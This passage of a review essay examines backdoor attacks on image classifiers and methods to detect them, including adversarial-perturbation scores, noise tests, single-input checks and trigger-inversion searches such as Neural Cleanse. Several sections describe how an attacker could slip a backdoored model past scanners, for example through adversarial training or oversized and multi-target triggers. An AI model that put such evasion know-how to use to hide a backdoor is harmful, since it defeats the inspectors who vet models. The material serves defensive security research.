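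Their repair method provides indirect support. They computed adversarial examples against a backdoored network and fine-tuned it on these examples with their correct labels, then on clean images, without using the trigger. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack success rate of BadNets from 100% to 1.09%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 94.67% to 94.20%. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left the attack success rate at 6.53% and reduced accuracy to 85.82%. With WaNet, the attack success rate fell from 99.50% to 0.46%, compared with 12.80% after fine-tuning on clean images alone. The adversarial examples evidently helped, which is expected if they share part of the trigger's path through the network, but training on them also changes the network in many other ways.

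### Alternative triggers

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, start from the same idea of a shared region in feature space. They argue that many different input patterns can lead into this region, so removing one trigger may leave the others working. To represent the route, they define a backdoor direction

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖₂

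where μ_clean is the average activation vector of correctly classified clean images and μ_trig is the average for the same images with the trigger added. Dividing by the length of the difference gives d a length of 1. Computing it requires the original trigger, so it is a way to study known backdoors and not a way to inspect an unknown model.

Abad and colleagues took the activations of 100 clean images in a network with a BadNets backdoor and moved them along d. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance between the clean and triggered activations, and to nearly 100% after the full distance. Moving activations along d can therefore produce the backdoor's answer without any change to the image. According to them, alternative triggers exist because a network turns many pixel values into far fewer features, so different pixel changes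 can cause the same movement along d.

The main experiments used two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Abad and colleagues poisoned 5% or 10% of the training images with one of four triggers: BadNets, Blend, WaNet or Input-Aware, which Mu and colleagues call DynamicAtt. The target was always class 0.

Untargeted PGD often caused errors, but they did not favour the target class. In the CIFAR-10 tests on ResNet-18, the target was among the least common wrong answers, and with WaNet it received only 1.03%. Abad and colleagues explain that the attack crosses the nearest class boundary, and for most images the backdoor region is not the nearest.

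Targeted PGD towards class 0 succeeded much more often. The table gives its attack success rates on ResNet-18 as percentages, first with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and then with 32/255.

| Dataset | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.2 / 99.9 | 97.0 / 99.7 | 99.1 / 100 | 22.3 / 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.2 / 98.4 | 72.9 / 95.5 | 83.1 / 99.2 | 7.1 / 82.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 34.5 / 93.2 | 91.5 / 98.1 | 50.6 / 96.4 | 10.7 / 68.8 |

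The Input-Aware results do not fit a simple version of the shortcut hypothesis, because a backdoor can evidently work well without making its target class easy to reach with small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 88.3% of images, but targeted PGD with the smaller budget reached the target class on only 22.3%.

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that high success rates are not enough to determine which route the perturbations took. They therefore built a guided attack that optimizes for both a higher target-class score and movement along d. With the larger budget, it succeeded on 63.4% to 100% of images, depending on the dataset and trigger. The guidance made the perturbations follow d more closely, but plain targeted PGD succeeded at least as often in all twelve ResNet-18 comparisons at that budget.

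With a budget of 8/255, the successful patterns generally cannot reproduce the original BadNets trigger, a white 3-by-3-pixel square. A more important difference is that Abad and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each image, so these "alternative triggers" are simply targeted adversarial perturbations. Abad and colleagues leave the search for a single pattern that works across images to future work.

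### Attacks after repair

Abad and colleagues then tested whether repairing a model also stops the guided attack, using two existing repair methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. BAN fine-tunes a network while applying small adversarial changes to its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate the internal attention maps of a clean network. Both methods usually reduced the original trigger's success rate to about 10%, the level expected by chance, but the guided attack still succeeded on most images.

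| Repair method | Original trigger after repair | Guided attack after repair |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 8.6–21.1% | 74.2–87.5% |
| NAD | 7.9–10.4% | 63.4–85.0% |

The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, more than 90% after repair, but neither method's results support it. Abad and colleagues did find rates above 90% in a different experiment, where they fine-tuned backdoored models on correctly labeled guided perturbations and then attacked again. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the new attack succeeded on 95.1% to 99.0% of images for BadNets, Blend and WaNet. For Input-Aware, it succeeded on 10.4% with ResNet-18 and 75.7% with VGG-19.

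For the first three triggers, the perturbations used in this fine-tuning still worked on more than 95% of images afterward. These results therefore show that the repair failed, not that it removed one trigger and left the rest of the backdoor intact.

### The missing control

Abad and colleagues tested clean models with the original triggers, but not with targeted PGD or the guided attack. The triggers led to the target class about as often as chance, 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. The researchers conclude that clean models have no inherent backdoor region, but the test shows only that a clean model does not respond to a pattern it never saw in training.

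Small perturbations can also make a clean model assign images to a chosen class, as Ilyas and colleagues did with CIFAR-10. A 98% success rate towards class 0 is therefore not by itself evidence of a backdoor. It would be evidence if the same attack worked much less often on a clean network, or towards the other nine classes of the backdoored one.

The results after repair should also be compared with results from a clean network. For NAD, Abad and colleagues had already trained one to serve as the teacher. If targeted attacks on that network also succeeded on 63% to 85% of images, the figures after repair would reflect ordinary brittleness, and the backdoor might be gone. If the attacks rarely succeeded, the evidence that the backdoor survived would be much stronger.

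The guided attack follows the backdoor direction, d, but does not show that only the backdoor created it. Abad and colleagues define the backdoor region as every set of activations that the final layer assigns to the target class, which includes the activations of genuine images of that class. Moving activations from the average clean image towards the average genuine "aeroplane" should also raise the "aeroplane" score, in a clean network as well as a backdoored one. To attribute d to the backdoor alone, they would need to show that it differs from this ordinary class direction.

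### How much an uneven count of errors reveals

The missing control does not affect the untargeted result, because one backdoored network whose errors avoid the target class is enough to refute the idea that backdoors always attract errors to that class. But Mu and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset, with closely related networks and some of the same triggers.

The two sets of models differed in several ways. Abad and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. Their backdoored ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 78.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with over 94% for the backdoored networks of Mu and colleagues. The WaNet trigger worked on only 60.3% of images for Abad and colleagues, compared with 99.5% for Mu and colleagues. A weaker backdoor might create a weaker shortcut, but the target class did not stand out even for Abad and colleagues' BadNets trigger, which worked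 on 97.3% of images. Neither group varied these conditions one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) found that backdoors made by editing weights directly may not show the concentration that poisoning produces.

Errors that gather in one class make a backdoor more likely, but an even spread does not rule one out. Suppose this concentration appears in 60% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones, and an inspector initially gives a model a 10% chance of having a backdoor. Finding the concentration raises that chance to 57%, while an even spread lowers it only to about 4.5%.

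Those rates are invented, and the real ones will depend on the dataset, the network and the attacker's method. The 5% for clean models may be too low for some networks, since universal perturbations favoured a few wrong labels even in a clean network. To use the error count, an inspector first needs to measure how uneven the errors normally are in clean models of the same design, trained on similar data.

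## Sensitivity scores for whole models and single inputs

A sensitivity score measures how easily perturbations make a model give wrong answers, while counting errors by class shows which classes those answers fall into. If poisoned training moves class boundaries closer to ordinary images, perturbations of a given size should cause more errors in a backdoored model than in a clean one. Tests on single inputs rely instead on the tendency of an image with a trigger to keep its label under a perturbation that would change a clean image's label. Both approaches did well in their first published tests, but adversarial training can lower a model's sensitivity without removing its backdoor.

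### Attack to Defend

Fares and Nandakumar (2024), in *Attack To Defend*, designed a score for an inspector who has only query access and a few clean images. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a reference model from scratch on the clean images. In the main tests these were 2% of the original training set, or 1,000 images for CIFAR-10.
2. Run PGD against the reference model with larger and larger budgets, and keep the smallest budget that turns nearly all its correct answers into wrong ones.
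3. Submit clean images to the suspect model and record its accuracy, A_C.
4. Submit the same images with the perturbations made for the reference model, and record the accuracy again, A_R.
5. Calculate the relative loss of accuracy and flag the model if it reaches a threshold.

The score is

S = (A_C − A_R) / A_C

If a suspect model's accuracy falls from 94% to 30%, S is 64/94, or 0.68. If it falls only to 45%, S is 49/94, or 0.52. Fares and Nandakumar found that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.7 usually worked. A threshold of 0.65 would flag the first model but not the second, while a threshold of 0.7 would flag neither. Dividing by A_C prevents a model from getting a low score just because it had little accuracy to lose.

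The inspector never computes a perturbation against the suspect model, so the test takes little computation. Reliable results required at least 100 perturbed images, or about 200 queries. Using perturbations computed on another model also keeps the scores of clean and backdoored models distinct. PGD run directly against a model with no special defence often reduces its accuracy to almost zero, so both clean and backdoored models would score close to 1.

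### Detection rates and the choice of threshold

Fares and Nandakumar trained 50 clean models for each of three datasets. They also trained 50 backdoored models for each of the two simplest attacks and 20 for each of the others, poisoning between 5% and 50% of the training images. They used four attacks on handwritten digits and all seven on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The two attacks not yet described are the label-consistent attack, which poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so no label looks wrong, and ISS, which adds a faint pattern computed separately for each image.

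The table gives the percentage of backdoored models detected, followed by the percentage of clean models wrongly flagged.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 92.8 / 6.8 | 98.8 / 5.2 |
| Blend | 80 / 6.8 | 100 / 5.2 |
| WaNet | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Input-Aware | 90 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Label-consistent | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| SIG | 100 / 0 | 91 / 0 |
| ISS | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

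On handwritten digits, the method detected 89.6% to 100% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged at most 0.4% of clean ones. Changing the design of the reference model made little difference. Average accuracy stayed between 92.8% and 100% across every pairing of three convolutional designs for the reference and suspect models. Fares and Nandakumar note that vision transformers still need testing.

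These rates are probably too optimistic, because Fares and Nandakumar set the threshold using the same models they tested the detector on. They chose the value that minimised false alarms, which requires knowing which models are clean. The score doesn't use the attack type, so one threshold applied to one set of clean models should give the same false alarm rate for every attack. On CIFAR-10 the rate is 6.8% for two attacks and zero for five, so either the threshold or the set of clean models must have changed between attacks. An inspector who doesn't know the attack cannot make that adjustment.

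AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold, and it ranged from 0.862 to 1. But some of these values are inconsistent with the detection rates. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, every backdoored model was reportedly detected with no false alarms. That requires every backdoored model to score above every clean one, which gives an AUC of 1. The reported AUC is 0.969, so the two results cannot come from the same set of scores.

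Even if none of the 50 clean models truly caused a false alarm, the long-run false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. Those 50 models also shared a training procedure, and clean models from many suppliers would probably vary more.

The amount of poisoning matters too. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a linear model and an approximation of a two-layer network, sensitivity after poisoning grows at least in proportion to

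(m/n) · ‖t‖

where m is the number of poisoned images, n is the number of clean ones and ‖t‖ is the size of the trigger. If real networks follow the same pattern, poisoning 0.5% of the data would have a tenth of the effect of poisoning 5%, the lowest rate in the tests of Attack to Defend. Backdoors can work at such low rates, as experiments on adversarial training show below.

### Do the trigger and the perturbation use the same neurons?

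To explain their results, Fares and Nandakumar compared the neurons affected by a trigger with those affected by an adversarial perturbation. They ran a clean image and its triggered copy through a model and listed the 10,000 neurons whose activations differed most. They did the same for the clean image and an adversarial version of it. They measured the overlap between the two lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 10,000 share 4,000 neurons, the overlap is 4,000/16,000, or 0.25.

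The overlap tended to be higher in models with a patch backdoor than in clean ones, on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The size of the difference depended on the network and the attack. Fares and Nandakumar conclude that poisoning creates an easy path through the network and that adversarial attacks use it.

The final label may explain at least part of the result, as with the activation distances of Mu and colleagues. In a backdoored model, both the trigger and the perturbation change the answer, while in a clean model the trigger usually does not. The overlap could therefore be higher in backdoored models even if the two changes took separate routes to the final layers. Restricting the comparison to early layers, or to perturbations that lead to a class other than the target, would help show whether the overlap comes from a shared label or a shared route.

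The overlap experiment also used different perturbations from the detector. Fares and Nandakumar measured overlap by attacking the backdoored model directly, so the search could find and follow its shortcut. The detector uses perturbations made for a reference model that has no backdoor, and nothing steers them towards the suspect model's shortcut. The high detection rate for Input-Aware backdoors also suggests that the detector does not depend on finding the shortcut, since Abad and colleagues found that targeted PGD often failed to reach the target class of such backdoors. Attack to Defend may be measuring a more general effect of poisoned training on the class boundaries. If so, a high score would still be useful evidence of poisoning, but it would not show that the perturbations had found the backdoor.

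### Earlier scores from universal perturbations

Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in *Cassandra*, had already proposed that backdoored models are easier to fool, and measured this with universal perturbations. They define attack difficulty as

γ = E / S

where E is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values and S is the share of images that the perturbation fools. If a pattern with a total change of 400 fools 80% of images, γ is 500. If another model needs a total of only 240 for the same success, its γ is 300, which makes it more suspicious.

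Cassandra detects backdoored models with a trained neural network rather than a cutoff on γ alone. Zhang and colleagues computed universal perturbations under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets for many models known to be clean or backdoored. They then trained the network to distinguish the two groups using the perturbations, the strongest 50-by-50-pixel region in each, and γ. They included the region because a local trigger might leave a visible trace in the perturbation.

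This detector correctly classified 92.5% of the 200 models in the first TrojAI dataset and 92.0% of the 1,000 in the second. Neural Cleanse, an earlier method that reconstructs triggers, classified 67.5% and 74.0% correctly. Without γ, Cassandra reached 85.0% on the first dataset, so the shape of the perturbations provided most of the information.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated γ separately for attacks towards each class and took an unusually low value as a sign of the target class. This method gave the right result for 70.0% to 76.1% of models, depending on the dataset, when they applied it to every model. The figure rose to between 88.1% and 94.7% when they first used the detector to decide which models had a backdoor.

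A detector trained on examples can learn the features of particular attacks rather than of backdoors in general. When Fares and Nandakumar tested Cassandra on GTSRB, it correctly classified 99% of models when distinguishing those with patch triggers from clean ones, but only 50%, no better than guessing, when the attacks were Input-Aware, label-consistent, SIG and ISS. Fares and Nandakumar designed a rival method, so their comparison deserves some caution, but a fall from 99% to 50% is too large to attribute to small differences in tuning.

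### Scores from random noise

Testing a model with random noise requires neither gradients nor a reference model. In *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020) fed noisy images to a model and recorded how often its highest class score exceeded a cutoff such as 0.95. Strong noise produced far more confident answers in their backdoored models than in their clean ones, because the target class acted as a "sink" for noisy inputs. The results were nearly the same with pure noise, so the test needs no data.

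With a confidence cutoff of 0.95, a clean ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 gave a confident answer to 18.9% of noise inputs, while versions with patch backdoors did so for 93.6% to 99.9%. For PyramidNet, another design, the rate was 0.3% when clean and between 43.6% and 99.9% when backdoored, depending on the target class. Each test took less than two seconds.

This sink appears only with large changes. Erichson and colleagues show that small noise changes each class score by zero on average, because the network behaves almost linearly. These tests used far stronger noise, so the score does not measure the sensitivity to small perturbations that PGD exploits.

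The gaps between clean and backdoored models are large, but Erichson and colleagues chose the noise strength for each network, from 4 to 100, after looking at where the two curves differed most. Their results list only one clean model per combination of network and dataset, so the normal variation among clean models is unknown. They also observed that a clean ResNet-18 classified noise more confidently early in training than later, so a clean but undertrained model might look backdoored.

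Ren and Li (2024), in *ProP*, short for propagation perturbation, add the noise inside the network, after the activation function in each layer. The noise is so strong that the input hardly affects the answer, and the test records how often each class wins over many runs. It summarises these shares as

β = (1 − p_max) × (s_rest / s_all)

where p_max is the largest share, s_all is the standard deviation of all the shares and s_rest is the standard deviation without the largest. With shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, β is about 0.44. With 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, it is about 0.0006, which suggests that one class dominates.

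Clean models averaged 0.305 on CIFAR-100, 0.576 on CIFAR-10 and 0.483 on GTSRB. The averages for five kinds of backdoor were between 0 and 0.099. Ren and Li report 100% detection, again with a threshold set empirically. Each average covers ten models, so the gap between averages does not show how close the most suspicious clean model came to the least suspicious backdoored one.

The formula is also flawed because β can be zero when no class dominates. For example, if one class receives 20% and nine others share the rest equally, s_rest is zero and so is β. The score also depends on network size. For GTSRB models with a patch backdoor, β fell from 0.253 with six convolutional layers to 0.003 with nine, so a threshold suited to large networks would miss the same attack in a small one.

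### Perturbing inputs from outside the training data

TRODO, a method by Mirzaei and colleagues, starts from images that belong to none of the model's classes. A clean classifier should have low confidence on such images. Mirzaei and colleagues hypothesize that poisoned training leaves "blind spots", regions where a backdoored model confidently classifies inputs unlike anything in the clean data. A perturbation should therefore raise a backdoored model's confidence more easily than a clean model's.

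If the inspector has some clean images, TRODO distorts them with rotations, elastic stretching and pasted fragments until they no longer look like normal members of their class. Otherwise it distorts images from Tiny ImageNet. It then uses PGD to change each distorted image so that the highest class score rises, whichever class that is, and averages the increases. Suppose the average highest score rises from 0.10 to 0.45 in a clean model and from 0.10 to 0.85 in a suspect model. The suspect model's increase is 0.75, compared with 0.35 for the clean model, and this larger increase counts as evidence of a backdoor. TRODO requires white-box access, unlike Attack to Defend.

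The inspector sets both the budget and the threshold using a separate clean model. The budget is the smallest that raises that model's average confidence to 0.5, and the threshold comes from a normal distribution fitted to the same model's scores. This is better than choosing a threshold from the test results because it needs no labelled backdoored models. But one clean model may not represent the range of clean models an inspector will encounter.

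Mirzaei and colleagues tested eight attacks on five datasets, with both single-target and all-to-all backdoors. Each combination of dataset and backdoor type had 160 clean and 160 backdoored models. For single-target backdoors, TRODO classified 90.7% of models correctly on average, or 79.4% without any of the original data. For all-to-all backdoors, the figures were 87.5% and 79.2%. On the harder TrojAI datasets, accuracy was between 77.2% and 86.2% in the first five rounds and 61.3% in round 11, where guessing would give about 50%.

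The results also depend on the confidence level that fixes the budget and on the starting images. On handwritten digits, lowering the confidence level from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 74.8%. The standard value of 0.5 was the best of seven on four of the five datasets. For CIFAR-10 models, starting from pictures of clothing gave 78.7% accuracy, while starting from STL-10, a set of photographs similar to CIFAR-10, gave 96.8%.

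### Adversarial training as a confounder

Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive whether or not it has a backdoor. An attacker could use it to get a backdoored model past Attack to Defend if the trigger still worked afterwards. Published results conflict on whether it would.

Fares and Nandakumar tried this by training a model on clean, triggered and adversarially perturbed images together. The attack success rate dropped substantially. They conclude that poisoning and adversarial training conflict, because poisoning teaches the model to assign triggered images to the target class, while adversarial training teaches it to assign perturbed images to their original class.

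Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found the reverse. They added a small patch as a trigger to training images of the target class, without changing any labels. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 64.1% of test images after ordinary training and 99.9% after adversarial training. On ImageNet, its success rate rose from 3.9% to 65.4%.

Their CIFAR-10 model shows that robustness and a working backdoor can coexist. Its accuracy was 79.3% on clean images and 48.9% under PGD, a relative loss of 0.38. Attack to Defend would probably have given a similar or lower score at the same budget, because perturbations computed on another model usually do less damage than those computed on the tested model. With a threshold of 0.6, the model would have passed even though its trigger worked almost every time.

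Weng and colleagues attribute the effect to the features a network uses. Adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features, and a patch that always appears with the target class is a very robust feature. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of the paper favoured this narrower explanation over a general conflict between adversarial and backdoor robustness. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) nevertheless summarises the paper and four other studies as finding that models made robust to certain adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors.

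*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) offers the best way to reconcile the results. They varied the trigger and the type and budget of the perturbations used in training, and found that all three affect the outcome. The table shows how often triggers worked on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training.

| Study | Trigger | Perturbations used in training | Trigger success |
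|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Patch | PGD, budget 8/255 | 99.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | Patch | ℓ∞, budget 12/255 | 100% |
| Gao and colleagues | Patch | ℓ∞, budget 16/255 | Close to 0% |
| Gao and colleagues | Patch | Small shifts in pixel positions | 3.0% |
| Gao and colleagues | Blended image | ℓ∞, budget 4/255 | 4.6% |

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes like the perturbations used in training. A faint image blended into the whole picture resembles a small ℓ∞ perturbation, so the network learns to ignore it. A bright patch changes a few pixels by much more than a small perturbation budget allows, so training with that budget gives the network no reason to ignore the patch. Training with shifted pixels did remove the patch backdoor, perhaps because the shifts distort the patch. Under ℓ∞ training, the patch backdoor worked with only 0.5% of the training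 images poisoned, a tenth of the lowest rate tested in Attack to Defend.

The largest budget, 16/255, also reduced accuracy on clean images to about 70%, compared with about 80% at 12/255. An attacker who wants a robust model with a working patch backdoor can therefore use an ordinary budget and keep the higher accuracy.

Mirzaei and colleagues trained backdoored models adversarially and found that several scanners did much worse on them. For single-target backdoors, MM-BD's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 62.1% and UMD's from 75.4% to 58.0%. The drop was smaller for FreeEagle (76.3% to 72.3%) and TRODO (90.7% to 87.3%), and ABS, already weak at 63.1%, stayed almost the same.

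TRODO may still work because adversarial training usually covers only images like those in the training set. A model trained this way can resist perturbations of such images and still give confident answers to perturbed images of other kinds. In results that Mirzaei and colleagues cite, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUC of 0.735, which fell to 0.174 under attack.

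However, their benchmark includes WaNet and Blend, and Gao and colleagues found that ℓ∞ adversarial training can largely remove both. If a trigger no longer works, a scanner that labels the model clean has not missed a usable backdoor. The comparison would be clearer if it counted only models in which the trigger still worked.

A shared experiment could settle most of the disagreement. Researchers would train clean and backdoored models with the same range of budgets, using both patches and whole-image triggers, and report each model's clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, trigger success and detector score. The results of Gao and colleagues suggest that the conflict Fares and Nandakumar describe would appear when the training perturbations cover the trigger, and the combination Weng and colleagues found would appear when they do not.

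Until then, a low sensitivity score is not good evidence that a model is clean. If a model is unusually robust, an inspector should compare it with clean models that were also adversarially trained, since a threshold set using ordinary models will be too high.

### Testing a single input

The user of a suspect model may want to know whether a particular input carries a trigger. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, compute one universal perturbation for the model from 300 clean images. They add it to each new input and compare the model's predicted labels with and without it. They treat the input as clean if the label changes and flag it as triggered if the label stays the same.

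The perturbation is aimed at the ordinary content of clean images, so it barely affects the trigger. Suppose a clean stop sign's correct class leads the next class by 3 points, while a triggered sign's target class leads by 12. A perturbation that cuts either lead by 5 points changes the prediction for the clean sign but not for the triggered one. A backdoored model can still be more sensitive overall, because that claim is about clean images. Those may lie close to a boundary, while triggered images can lie deep inside the target class's region.

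Xue and colleagues tested 2,000 triggered and 2,000 clean images for each of three datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Triggered images flagged | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.63% | 9.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.76% | 10.18% |
| GTSRB | 99.91% | 1.15% |

Detection stayed above 95% with more transparent triggers, and above 98% with patches as small as 2 by 2 pixels. STRIP, an earlier test that blends an input with other images and checks whether the label stays stable, flagged 63.40% to 96.32% of triggered images. STRIP was at a disadvantage because these triggers were faint and blending can wash them out.

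Using a universal perturbation is important because an ordinary attack starts from the input's current label, which for a triggered image is the target class. The attack therefore works against the trigger, and the label may change just as it would for a clean image. When Xue and colleagues used PGD, detection fell to 91.52% in the worst case, and with DeepFool, which moves an input toward the nearest class boundary, it fell to 65.22%. These attacks also left the labels of many clean images unchanged, about a third in the worst case for PGD. PGD usually changes far more labels in an undefended model, so weak attack settings may explain part of the difference in detection.

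False alarms limit the test's practical value. If one input in 1,000 carries a trigger, only about 1% of the warnings for the CIFAR-10 model would be correct.

On the two datasets with ten equally common classes, the false alarm rate is close to 10%, the share of images in each class. A universal perturbation that pushed most images into a single class would produce this result, because images already in that class would keep their labels. Counting the false alarms by class would test this explanation.

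Xue and colleagues go further and treat an unchanged label as proof that the model has a backdoor, but labels can also stay unchanged in clean models. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues left between 6% and 22% of labels unchanged in clean ImageNet networks. The test would flag all those images although there was no trigger. Adversarial training could add to these false positives, since more clean images would keep their labels.

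## Searching for one perturbation that works on many inputs

Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for a pattern that acts as a trigger in a given model. Unlike a sensitivity score, it gives the inspector a suspected target class and a candidate pattern to try on new images. Most methods look for one pattern that makes the model assign many images to the same class. Clean models have universal perturbations too, so finding such a pattern does not prove that the model has a backdoor. The inspector must judge whether the pattern is much smaller or much more effective than those that arise from ordinary training.

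### Why a shared pattern is stronger evidence

A shared perturbation has to work on all the images at once. Suppose each of 100 images has one sensitive direction, and moving the image a distance of 1 in that direction takes it into class A. A perturbation computed separately for each image then has a length of 1. If the 100 directions are all at right angles to each other, a shared perturbation must include a movement of 1 in each, so its length is √100, or 10. If the directions are all the same, a shared perturbation of length 1 is enough.

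Poisoned training may create a shortcut, a common direction that moves many inputs into the target class. Clean models can also have shared directions to some extent, because the weak directions of different images are partly related. The evidence for a backdoor is therefore a shared perturbation that is unusually small compared with those needed for other classes. This comparison can be made within the suspect model, which is useful when an inspector has no clean model of the same design.

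### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, built a detector on this comparison. It treats each class in turn as the possible target and looks for the smallest patch that sends images from all the other classes to it. The program applies a patch to an image x by calculating

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

at every pixel. Δ is the pattern, which has a colour for each pixel. The mask m is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces the image at that pixel. If a value is 100 in the image and 250 in the pattern, a mask value of 0.2 gives 130 and a mask value of 1 gives 250. For each possible target class t, the program then solves

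minimise over m and Δ: the average of L(x′, t) + λ · (the sum of all mask values)

where L(x′, t) is the loss for class t. The first term pushes the images towards t, and the second penalises large patterns. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the clean images. An opaque 4-by-4 square has a size of 16 whatever its colour, so this search can produce the small bright patches that a tight ℓ∞ budget excludes.

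The search gives one pattern size per class, and an outlier test then checks whether any of them is unusually small. Suppose the sizes for ten classes are 98, 102, 95, 105, 100, 97, 110, 103, 99 and 22. Their median is 99.5. The median distance from that value is 3.0, and multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The anomaly index of the smallest pattern is

|22 − 99.5| / (1.4826 × 3.0) ≈ 17.4

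Neural Cleanse flags a class as an outlier if its pattern is smaller than the median and its anomaly index exceeds 2.

If the smallest size is 88 instead of 22, the median and the median distance stay the same and the index is 2.6, which is still above the cutoff of 2. The test flags the class even though its pattern is only 12% smaller than the median, because the other sizes happen to be close together. The cutoff also isn't adjusted for the number of classes. If the sizes in clean models followed a normal distribution, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling far enough below the median to be flagged, and about 21% of clean ten-class models would have at least one flagged class.

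Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They planted backdoors in four by poisoning, as in BadNets, and took the other two from an earlier attack whose trigger is designed to excite chosen neurons. The smallest pattern had an index above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in the matching clean ones. But in a model that recognises 1,283 faces, the test flagged 23 classes besides the true target. Wang and colleagues consider these flags useful warnings, since the classes are easier to reach than most. Six pairs of models are too few to estimate a false positive rate.

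In the four poisoned models, the recovered patterns resembled the triggers and appeared in the same place. In three of these models, their sizes were between 12.0 and 22.8, compared with 16 to 25 for the real triggers. In the other two models, the search found patterns that also led to the target class but appeared elsewhere in the image and were at most a sixth of the trigger's size.

A repair experiment gives better evidence that the patterns were related to the backdoors. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on correctly labeled images that carried the recovered pattern, which reduced the original trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less in all six models. In the four poisoned models, fine-tuning on clean images alone left the rate above 93%, so the drop depended on the recovered pattern. In the other two, clean images alone reduced the rate to 10.9% and zero, so their repair is little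 evidence that the pattern was related to the backdoor.

An attacker can evade the outlier test by using a large trigger or many target classes. In 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs, the test failed once the white square used as the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. It also failed when more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets, because small patterns were no longer unusual. The search still recovered the triggers in that case. When nine triggers led to the same class, one run of the search recovered only one.

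The search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, for the model with 1,283 faces. Wang and colleagues report up to 17 days for their largest models. Stopping every search early, then completing only the most promising ones and a random sample for comparison, reduced the 5.2 hours to 1.3.

### Searching each pair of classes

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger works on images of every class, but an attacker can plant one that works mainly on a single source class. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, therefore search every ordered pair of source and target classes, or 90 pairs for ten classes. They look for triggers too faint for people to notice, so they add a perturbation to the whole image instead of pasting a patch. The perturbation starts at zero and grows by gradient steps that raise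 the average probability of the target class. The search stops once the classifier assigns 80% of the source images to that class, which keeps the perturbation small without a size penalty.

To test for outliers, Xiang and colleagues take the reciprocal of each perturbation's size, so that the most suspicious pairs have the largest values. One target class can account for at most 9 of the 90 pairs. They therefore set aside the 9 largest values and fit a gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive quantities, to the other 81, allowing for the missing top end. If r is the largest of all the values and G(r) is the fitted chance that a clean pair falls below it, the chance that at least one of 90 clean pairs would reach r is

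p = 1 − G(r)⁹⁰

If one clean pair in 100 would reach the observed value, p is 0.60, which is not suspicious. If only one in 10,000 would reach it, p is 0.009, well below the usual cutoff of 0.05. Unlike the cutoff in Neural Cleanse, the formula accounts for the number of comparisons, but it treats the pairs as independent even though many share a class.

The table compares several versions of each method on CIFAR-10, with 25 models per row. It shows the percentage of models flagged. For backdoored models, a flag counts only if the method identifies the right target class and, for the class-pair search, a correct source class.

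| Models | Class-pair search | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel trigger, one source class | 92–100 | 36–56 |
| Faint chessboard, one source class | 92 | 16–64 |
| Faint chessboard, nine source classes | 100 | 88–100 |
| Clean | 0 | 4–28 |

Three of the four versions of Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 16% to 28% of the clean models, close to the 21% expected from the cutoff alone. Xiang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse with a fixed λ and required the pattern to work on only 50% or 80% of images, so their comparison may understate how well it can perform. But better settings would probably not remove its weakness with a single source class, because that weakness comes from its design.

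Setting aside the largest values was essential. When Xiang and colleagues fitted the distribution to all 90 values, detection fell to between 44% and 52%. A backdoor planted for one source class often worked on images of other classes too, so several pairs had unusually small perturbations, which skewed the estimate of what was normal.

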